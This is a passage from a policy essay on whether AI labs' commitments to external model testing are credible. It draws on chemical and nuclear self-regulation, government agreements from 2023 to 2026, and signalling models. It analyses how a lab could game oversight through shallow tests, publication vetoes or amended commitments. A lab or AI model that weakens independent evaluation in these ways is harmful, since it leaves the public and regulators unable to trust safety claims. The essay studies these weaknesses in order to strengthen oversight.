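King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company is doing. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants itself and has the backing of a government regulator. It had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success.

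In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the chemical industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certification for Responsible Care itself.

Third-party certification should have helped if the main problem was that nobody checked, but two later studies found no clear benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant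 effect on accidents. Certification may still have had an effect that was too small to detect or that varied between plants.

Still, these results give reason to doubt that outside testers can solve the problem merely by being there. An auditor can confirm that a company follows a procedure even if the procedure does little good. Similarly, an evaluator might confirm that a lab gave the access it promised even if that access was too limited to reveal much. King argues in the Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need impartial checks as well as coercion, either from campaigners or through the threat of regulation. The two certification studies are consistent with that view but don't confirm it, because they measured the effect of audits, not penalties.

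The programme continues, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Working out how much of that cut is due to Responsible Care would require figures for similar companies outside the programme.

AI labs would be harder to study in this way. King and Lenox could check companies' claims only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they doubted such a study would be possible in many other industries. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous each lab's models are.

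### Why AI labs might do better

The sceptics' argument is strongest when labs choose only once, but labs release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each lab in the worked example keeps testing until the other refuses, and then stops for good. A lab that refuses gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, while a lab that keeps testing gets 1 every time. Even with no penalty from the public, a lab does at least as well by testing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

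Repetition helps less against shallow testing, because a lab cannot retaliate against something it hasn't noticed. Suppose a lab values each round at 90% of the one before and would lose all future trust if caught once. Observers would then need about a 28% chance of catching it in each round to deter it. If it values each round at only half the one before, even certain detection would not deter it. A lab that thinks the next model or two will decide the race may well give later rounds that little weight. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a game that labs play only once.

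Retaliation also requires the careful lab to be willing to stop testing, and Anthropic's September promise of embedded evaluators did not depend on what rivals did. That makes the promise more reassuring to the public, but it removes the threat that would deter rivals from shirking in a repeated game, so most of the punishment would have to come from outsiders.

The small number of frontier labs is a better reason for optimism. A handful of companies can watch each other more easily than the 160 in Responsible Care could, and a small group is more likely to have one member that cares enough to bear most of the cost. King and Lenox think DuPont may have had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that joining was worthwhile whatever other companies did. A leading AI lab might adopt external testing for the same reason, but its rivals could then leave the work to it, so we can't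 infer from its willingness to go first whether they will follow. Having few competitors also helps less if the race is close, since both Armstrong and colleagues and Askell and colleagues expect a narrow lead to encourage risk-taking.

Finally, an accident at one lab could hurt all of them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, collected evidence of this from other industries. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average, and the accident at Three Mile Island reduced the value of electricity companies across the US. The founding chairman of the nuclear institute called each plant operator "a hostage of each other".

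This gives a lab a good reason to want its rivals tested, but not necessarily to open its own models to testers. It has good reason to do that only if it expects to bear enough of the harm from its own accidents. In the worked example, an expected loss of 2.5 from flaws that only full testing would find has the same effect as an expected penalty of 2.5, without anyone having to catch the lab cheating. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model lose everything in a disaster and still take risks, because they also care about who wins.

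When one company's accident hurts the others, companies can also choose to protect their shared reputation instead of fixing the danger. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did less harm to other companies in the industry after the Responsible Care program began, even though King and Lenox had found no sign that members were cutting emissions faster than nonmembers. Labs that fear a rival's accident could likewise agree on external testing that reassures the public but is easy for all of them to pass.

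## The case that governments spread the practice

Labs that adopt the same practice may all be answering the same request from officials rather than copying each other. Seven companies promised external testing on a single day in July 2023, in a text the White House had arranged. Ten months later, 16 companies signed a similar text at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. If officials are the main reason external testing spread, Anthropic's example mattered less than Amodei believes, and a lab that goes first cannot count on its rivals to follow when no government is asking them to.

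### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they committed to "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. Red-teaming means trying to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or make it misbehave. The companies agreed to draw on independent experts and pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They also agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations and reward outsiders who found flaws.

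It is less clear which models the commitments cover. They apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", examples of which include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, almost every later flagship model counts. But if the frontier moves as the industry advances, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test its models. The named examples favour the first reading but don't settle the question.

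The Biden administration offered the companies public credit and a period of self-regulation. It also promised executive action and bipartisan legislation, and the companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Until then, a company that broke its commitments faced no stated penalty. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) reported that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

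### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK added governments as testers at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met all seven companies that had signed in Washington, along with Mistral and xAI. They signed no contract, but the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, gives the job of external testing to governments, which recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after release. The companies were responsible for their own work to "devise and conduct safety testing". The companies did not promise in the statement to give anyone a model.

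The UK Government's press release presented this as a move away from leaving the judgement of safety "solely with the companies". The more practical step was launching the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, whose first task was to prepare for the models due out in 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers also agreed during the summit to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet done so. Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

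Those agreements, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, covered a much wider range of companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 signatories, including the large American companies; Cohere and Mistral; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East; and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. Meta and xAI also signed. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

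At the AI Seoul Summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to follow "current best practices", including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the text. The phrase about red-teaming had also appeared in the White House commitments. This is some of the best evidence that governments spread the practice. Engineers who choose Anthropic over OpenAI put pressure on OpenAI, but it is hard to see how they put any on Samsung or Naver, which both signed.

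The governments' main leverage was the deadline, because a company without a framework would stand out at the French summit. The text had no penalties, and companies could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why. Under another clause, companies were to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing their risks.

### The US institute's agreements

The summit texts recorded intentions, but the US government's testing institute made agreements with individual companies about access to their models. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The institute, now called CAISI, has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

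Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. All of them allow government staff to evaluate models before and after release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, stated in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is close to the first of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased.

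The institute offers companies a single contact in government and testing in classified settings. Classified testing matters for dangers such as weapons design, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Any improvements companies make as a result are voluntary, and NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a company that stops cooperating.

Even so, the companies that signed in May 2026 may have felt some pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a planned order, and that an early draft would have required testing before release. Google DeepMind signed its agreement the same spring. This fits the idea that companies volunteer for testing when they expect it to become mandatory, though the reports don't show whether the briefing came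 before the signing.

President Trump signed a much softer order on 2 June. Developers may choose to submit a model, and if it passes a classified threshold for hacking ability, they give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the change as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The order also rules out compulsory licensing.

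*Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, published in The Decoder, questioned how voluntary such cooperation can be when the same government is willing to pressure AI companies. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the episode is not evidence that the government punishes companies for refusing tests, but it does give companies a more general reason to avoid conflict with the government.

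In August, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss the new testing framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework that month but had still not published it in September. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a participating lab was doing what it had agreed to.

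### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most demanding provisions on external evaluation. For models that could pose what EU law calls systemic risk, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

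Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing provisions, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is voluntary, but it gives signatories a clearer way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. Companies that don't sign have to satisfy regulators in some other way. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the code the only one of these instruments backed by a large legal penalty.

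The penalty applies to breaches of the Act, however, and the Act only recommends outside evaluation, so the penalty puts only indirect pressure on companies to allow it. Meta still has to assess its models' risks, but it has not promised to let independent evaluators do so. A signatory that skips the external evaluation would lose an easy way to show compliance, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the company had broken the law.

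### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to four layers of protection:

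- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Under the third layer, an outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrow check, since a company could pass with weak controls that worked as designed. The auditor doesn't have to find out what the model can do, and the signatories did not promise to publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't name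 a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The government offered to let the industry police itself. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with growing calls for regulation. Illinois had moved to require safety audits, California had set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent evaluation. The companies therefore had reason to show that they could manage without stricter laws. The Accord itself suggested only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology develops.

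Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal penalties. Still, Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model caused serious harm, a developer with no outside auditor might then find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care. This is a lawyers' forecast that only a court case could test.

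The administration has also followed up. Jay Clayton, who leads its new Super Intelligence Force, said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", and his task force is considering compulsory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed with them that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the earlier voluntary commitments set companies a deadline for having an outside tester in place.

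### How brokering changes a lab's choice

A government that brokers external testing begins by asking all the labs to commit at once. In the earlier two-lab example, neither lab wanted to risk testing alone. If both sign on the same day, neither has to go first and hope the other follows.

The labs also sign the same text. When a lab makes a promise by itself, a rival can respond with a promise that sounds similar but commits it to less, as may have happened with Altman's "we will do the same." A common text sets a minimum and lets journalists and officials hold every signatory to the same wording.

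Signing together doesn't stop a lab from backing out, though. With no public penalty for refusing, the lab in the example still gets 2 if it skips the tests while its rival carries them out, and only 1 if both test. A state institute can help by supplying staff, expertise and secure facilities that the lab would otherwise have to find or pay for.

If the institute's help cuts the cost of testing from 3 to 1.5, each lab nets 2.5 when both test, more than the 2 it would get by refusing while its rival tests. Testing alone still brings −3.5, however, so a lab should test only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its rival will too. A convenor who gets both labs to sign in public can supply much of that confidence.

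Finally, the government publishes the list of signatories, so everyone can see who is missing. In the example, this raises the penalty for refusing. After the Accord, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to controls and audits. That statement would be uncomfortable for a major American lab that had not joined.

But it is unclear how much being absent harms a company. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their agreements with CAISI 21 months after Anthropic and OpenAI, although NIST called the new agreements "expanded" collaborations, which suggests some earlier contact. Meta was not among the five companies in NIST's and MeriTalk's accounts. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are missing from the Accord. The US institute also dealt with companies separately and at different times, so its agreements fit the brokering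 mechanism less well than the summits do.

Labs may have their own reasons for wanting a government to organise them. On the day of Trump's June order, OpenAI called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder thinks this probably reflected both real concern about safety and commercial interest, because large companies can afford reviews that smaller ones can't, and the requirement might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market. Government involvement may also make cooperation between competitors look less like collusion, but it does not remove the legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the labs' alleged coordination on slowing development, and Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns.

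### How little a signatory could do

Brokering is much better at getting companies to sign than at making them test thoroughly. In the example with a state institute, a lab that passes off a shallow test as a full one still gets 3.5, compared with 2.5 for running the full test. To prevent this, the commitment would have to specify access, time and publication, or the institute would have to be able to insist on them. Officials who need every major company's signature have a reason to keep the wording vague, because each extra requirement gives some company a reason not to sign.

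Most of the texts leave a great deal of room.

| Instrument | Key wording or condition | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-teaming that draws on "independent domain experts" | Hire a few specialists to try a nearly finished model, then summarise their work in a report |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Governments recognise an "increasing role" in external evaluation | Nothing beyond its own tests |
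| Seoul, 2024 | "Current best practices", including external red-teaming | The same brief red-teaming, with a framework that explains that outsiders play no other part |
| US institute, 2024 and 2026 | Agreements that "enable" evaluation before release | Provide a model shortly before launch, since the announcement of 2026 sets no minimum time |
| EU code, 2025 | "Appropriate" access for evaluators | Give limited access, or argue that the model is as safe as an earlier one |
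| White House Accord, 2026 | An auditor checks that controls operate "as intended" | Hire a firm to confirm that existing controls run as designed |

A company could do the minimum in good faith. In 2023, nobody knew how to test these models well, and the White House commitments described safety evaluation as an open area of science. A rigid standard might have entrenched poor methods. The Accord was written three years later, after CAISI alone had completed dozens of evaluations, yet it is no more precise than the White House commitments about what an outside tester should be able to see.

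The minimum is also a poor guide to what companies do. Labs have given models without safeguards to CAISI, although none of the public texts required it. The vagueness matters more for explaining why labs do this, because a lab that goes far beyond what it signed must have other reasons too.

### Did governments copy the leading labs?

The obvious objection is that officials wrote down what the best labs were already doing. METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude four months before the White House commitments. The Seoul text refers to external red-teaming as one of the "current best practices". NCC Group, a security company, observed in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the Seoul outcomes matched what most frontier companies were already doing. Seventeen days before the Accord, Amodei called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators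 far more access than the Accord requires.

This is good evidence that governments did not invent external testing, but they may still have spread it. A practice can begin in one or two labs and reach the others only when a government asks for it. In that case, Anthropic and OpenAI would deserve credit for showing that testing was possible, and officials for making it common. That would not be a race to the top, which requires rivals to adopt testing because of the leader's example.

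Companies that had no external testing before they signed can help show whether governments or imitation spread the practice. If governments were responsible, these companies should have started testing soon after signing, probably with a state institute as the tester. If they waited until recruits and customers complained, imitation is more likely. Leading labs are weaker evidence because they would have tested anyway.

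The terms that later labs adopted also help show whether they were following governments or rivals. A lab following governments has no obvious reason to go beyond the official text. A lab that gives evaluators a right to publish shortly after a rival does, without any government requesting it, is probably responding to the rival. Stopping at the official minimum suggests that a lab is following governments, although a lab that copied its rival only in name would look much the same.

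Changes in government provide another test. The Trump administration renegotiated the US institute's first agreements around its own priorities, and NIST now describes the work mainly in terms of national security. If labs had been testing to please officials, outside work on subjects Washington cared less about, such as bias, should have shrunk while work on hacking and weapons continued. Such a shift would be less likely if labs were competing for a good reputation with staff and customers. The test is imperfect because labs still faced pressure from the UK institute and the EU code.

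The most direct evidence would be the drafts and correspondence behind these texts. They would show whether officials took the wording on external testing from a lab's existing policy, whether a reluctant company agreed because the others had, and which requirements were dropped so that everyone would sign.

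## When a testing commitment is a costly signal and when it is cheap talk

Almost any lab could have signed the texts that governments drafted, so a signature reveals little about how careful the lab is. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1970s: a seller, worker or company knows something its audience can't check, and wants the audience to believe a flattering claim whether or not it is true. Whether the audience should believe the claim depends largely on how much someone would have to give up to make it if it were false.

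*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the classic example of a costly signal, showing why employers might pay more for a degree that teaches nothing useful. Workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who cannot tell them apart when hiring. An amount of education y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with that much education and 1 to everyone else, so getting it raises a worker's pay by 1. If y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by getting it. Employers are therefore right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though it taught the workers nothing.

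Education is a costly signal here because it costs the two types of worker different amounts. If it cost them the same, either both would get it or neither would, however expensive it was.

### How a promise can separate careful labs from careless ones

Suppose outsiders cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one. The numbers are again illustrative. External testing costs either lab 1 in staff time, and a lab loses another 10 if the evaluators publish a damaging finding. The probability of such a finding is 0.1 for the careful lab and 0.6 for the careless one. The expected cost of testing is therefore 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 for the careful lab and 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7 for the careless one.

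If promising external testing earns a lab trust worth 4, the careful lab gains 2 by promising and the careless lab would lose 3. Only the careful lab promises, so outsiders can identify it before testing starts. This works only if the trust is worth more than the careful lab gives up by promising (2) and less than the careless lab would give up (7).

If the reward is above 7, both labs promise. Anthropic hopes a race to the top will have this result, but the promise then no longer distinguishes the careful lab from the careless one, so outsiders have to rely on the test results. If they initially thought a lab was equally likely to be careful or careless, a damaging report should lower their estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50% to about 14%, and a clean report should raise it to about 69%.

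If labs can veto publication, outsiders can't use a promise to test or a clean public record to tell the careful lab from the careless one. Neither lab expects to lose the 10, so both promise testing, giving up 1 for a reward of 4. The careless lab's record stays clean because it would suppress any damaging report.

Whether the careful lab wants a veto depends on whether outsiders read the terms. If they give full credit for any promise of testing, the careful lab nets 3 with a veto and 2 without one, so it keeps the veto. If they know about the veto and give the promise only half the credit, because it could equally well come from either lab, the careful lab nets 1 with the veto. It then does better by giving up the veto, which shows that it is different from the other lab and nets it 2.

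Short or shallow tests can also stop the promise from working as a signal, even if evaluators are free to publish everything. If evaluators have time to find only a quarter of the problems they would otherwise find, the expected costs fall to 1.25 for the careful lab and 2.5 for the careless one. Both are below 4, so both labs make the promise.

### What a costless promise can convey

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what someone can credibly say when talking is free and nobody can check the claim. Economists call this cheap talk. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to choose an action that matches the number, but the speaker wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount b.

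The number could be how safe a lab's model is, and the action how much freedom an official gives the lab. Suppose b is 0.1, so the lab wants slightly more freedom than the facts justify. The lab can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3, but not the exact number, because the official would expect it to exaggerate. The official responds to "below" with 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so it has no preference. A lab below 0.3 prefers the lower response, because the higher one would give it more freedom than it wants.

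Once b reaches 0.25, nothing the lab says is informative. Nor is anything said by a lab that wants to look as safe as possible whatever the facts, which is probably a better description of a company launching a product. Cheap talk is more credible where interests overlap. A lab that fears an accident with its own model, for example, has good reason to tell an evaluator honestly where to look, even if it would say in a press release that everything was fine.

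### When silence is bad news

Some evidence, such as an evaluator's signed report, is easy to withhold but hard to fake. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show why an audience can sometimes treat silence about such evidence as a sign that it is unfavorable.

Five labs, for example, might have reports that score them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Outsiders know that each lab got a different one of these scores, but not which. If all five keep quiet, outsiders assume that each is average, a 3, so the lab with a 5 publishes. The average among the silent labs falls to 2.5, so the lab with a 4 publishes too. The same reasoning leads the labs with a 3 and a 2 to publish, and only the lab with a 1 has nothing to gain by doing so. In that case, a veto over publication would be almost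 useless, because outsiders would assume the worst about any lab that used it.

This reasoning fails if publishing harms a lab enough, perhaps because a report exposes trade secrets. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 1.2 points of trust. The labs with 5 and 4 still publish, but the lab with a 3 stays silent along with the two worst, because publishing would gain it only 1 point over the three remaining labs' average of 2.

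It also fails if a lab might have nothing to publish. If there is a 50% chance that nobody has tested a given lab, outsiders should rate a silent lab at about 2.6, because it may have no results to share. Labs with scores of 1 or 2 can then stay silent, and outsiders can't tell them apart from untested labs. The argument also requires an audience that notices the silence and can trust what is published. A lab's own summary of an outside report is much easier to slant than the report itself.

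External testing often does not meet these conditions. Brundage and colleagues found that labs usually grant access to non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. When no report appears, outsiders may therefore not know whether nobody tested the model, the evaluators found nothing, or the lab withheld permission to publish.

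The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how this can happen. One classes the agreement's own terms as confidential, so an assessor could not have disclosed the approval requirement on its own initiative. Another ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results without approval only if they come from the publicly released version of a model. Two years is a long time in this industry, since GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5 after little more than one. However, OpenAI did make its assessors' silence easier to interpret by publishing the extracts.

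### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied signalling theory to governments and companies working on AI. They used four types of cost that Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguished by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later:

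- Sunk costs are paid at the start and never recovered. A lab might build a secure facility for outside evaluators.
- Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender pays later, such as the staff time needed to support evaluators on each new model.
- Tied-hands costs fall on the sender only if it breaks its word. CSET puts public commitments to test AI models in this group.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. A lab might develop tools for inspecting its models that pay for themselves only if evaluators use them and find flaws early.

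CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender will be penalized for backing down. This condition is weaker than Spence's because a careless lab may find its promise easy to keep. In the example with a veto, the careless lab never needs to back down, so even a huge penalty would not deter it from promising. The penalty makes a promise informative only if a careless lab would find the promise harder to keep than a careful lab would.

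Quek tested how costs affect credibility in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened to go to war with another over territory. The threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and participants rated how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

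Quek's results suggest that mild embarrassment over a broken promise may be too small a penalty to convince anyone. However, the participants were judging an imaginary country's threat, which is very different from judging a company. They also knew exactly what the signal cost, while a recruit or journalist usually has to guess what testing costs a lab.

### The delayed release of Claude

CSET's main example of a costly signal from an AI lab is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classes the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and argues that the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back to avoid starting a race. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023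 and lost the market lead because of the delay.

The paper gives a less favorable assessment of the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Researchers valued the card's account of the model's risks, but ChatGPT's release four months earlier overshadowed it by pushing competitors to speed up or bypass their own safety reviews.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote this comparison. She later said that it enraged Altman and that he then tried to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner's board seat is a reason to read the comparison with care, although it gave her no obvious motive to flatter a competitor.

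Anthropic's decision to hold back a product that could have led the market was clearly costly, but it was hard for outsiders to interpret. To them, a cautious lab looks much like one with an unfinished product or too few chips. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily a company can send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show. A less careful company that was late for other reasons could have claimed afterwards that it had waited out of caution.

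Anthropic could also have ended the delay at any time. The delay is evidence that Anthropic would give up revenue, which is different from letting outsiders look for its mistakes and publish them.

### Which clauses are costly

Most testing commitments combine several clauses, and a lab can make an expensive promise in one while keeping a cheap way out in another.

| Clause | Main cost to the lab | Can the lab take it back? | Can outsiders see what happened? |
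|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Staff time and some delay on each model | Yes, for the next model | Only if the lab or evaluator reports the dates and the access given |
| Right to publish | Harm from damaging findings, expected to be higher for a careless lab | Difficult during a signed contract, easy when it ends | Yes, if the contract terms are public |
| Named evaluator | Small, but the evaluator can contradict the lab | Yes, by choosing another | Yes |
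| Fixed dates | Embarrassment if it misses them | Yes, but the change is visible | Yes |
| Evaluator's power to delay release | Lost revenue, expected to be higher for a careless lab | Yes, unless a contract or law prevents it | Rarely, if the lab never announced a launch date |
| Lab's right to amend | None; it lowers the cost of the other clauses | It is the way to take the others back | Only if the lab publishes old versions and marks the changes |

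Giving evaluators access before release takes careful and careless labs about the same amount of staff time. The cost differs between them because of what evaluators find and what happens next, so access is a weak signal by itself. It is also an installment cost of the kind that Quek thinks may need support from a tied-hands commitment, because the sender can stop incurring it. A lab that opens one model to evaluators can decline to open the next.

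The right to publish is the most important term in the example, but its value depends on the wording. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. A lab can protect trade secrets under the same limit by removing specific details. If the contract instead requires the lab's "approval" to publish and doesn't list the grounds for refusing it, the lab has a veto, even if it has never used it.

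Naming the evaluator and setting dates takes little effort, but it makes the rest of the commitment easier to check. If a lab promises only that "independent experts" will test its models, no particular person or organisation is in a position to complain when the testing doesn't happen. If it names an organisation and a starting date, journalists know whom to ask and when. And if the lab announces a test in advance but then reports nothing, outsiders can no longer put its silence down to the innocent explanation that nobody tested the model.

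The power to delay a release can be the costliest clause in a testing commitment. Suppose a damaging finding in the separating example also triggers a delay that costs the lab 15. The careful lab's expected cost rises from 2 to 3.5, and the careless lab's from 7 to 16. A reward of 4 still attracts only the careful lab. So does a reward of 10, which would have attracted both labs without the delay. But if the delay costs 30, the careful lab's expected cost rises to 5, and it too refuses a reward of 4. A commitment can be so costly that even a careful lab won't make it, or will abandon it later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

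A delay is also very hard to see from outside, because if a lab never announced a launch date, the public can't tell whether an evaluator held up the model. A lab could also give evaluators the power to delay a launch and then pressure them not to use it.

The lab's right to amend its commitment can undo all the other terms. If a lab can withdraw after reading a damaging draft, and loses only 2 in embarrassment by doing so, the careless lab's expected loss is 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. It will therefore promise testing for a reward of 4. The penalty for withdrawing would have to exceed 5 to deter it.

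Few people noticed at the time, for example, when Anthropic amended its safety framework. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company promised in September 2023 to define its ASL-4 protections by the time it reached the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. When asked, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

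Labs sometimes need to amend their commitments, since a test that made sense for one model may be useless for the next. A notice period would preserve most of a commitment's value as a signal. For example, a lab could promise that changes would apply only to models whose testing had not yet begun, which would stop it from withdrawing after seeing the results.

### Rich labs and easy tests

A promise to allow external testing may show that a lab is rich rather than careful. Suppose the reward for promising is worth 4 to any lab. A wealthy but careless lab spends 0.2 on staff time and has a 60% chance of a damaging finding, which would cost it 3. Its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2, so it promises. A small, careful lab spends 3.5 on staff time and has only a 10% chance of a damaging finding, but that finding would cost it 10. Its expected cost is 3.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.5, so it refuses. Outsiders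 who took the promise as a sign of care would then trust the careless lab over the careful one.

This is a serious problem for promises that mainly require time or money, and free help from a government institute only partly solves it. It is less serious where evaluators can publish their findings, because a large company with big customers and investors may have more to lose from bad news than a small one. Even so, comparing labs of similar size is safer than treating a small company's refusal as evidence of carelessness.

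Labs can also promise tests that they expect to pass. A careless lab may have excellent biological safeguards but poor control over how its staff use models. If it invites outsiders to examine only those safeguards, its chance of a damaging finding might be 0.1, the same as the careful lab's, and it would pay only 2. The results could be accurate and still give a false impression of the lab.

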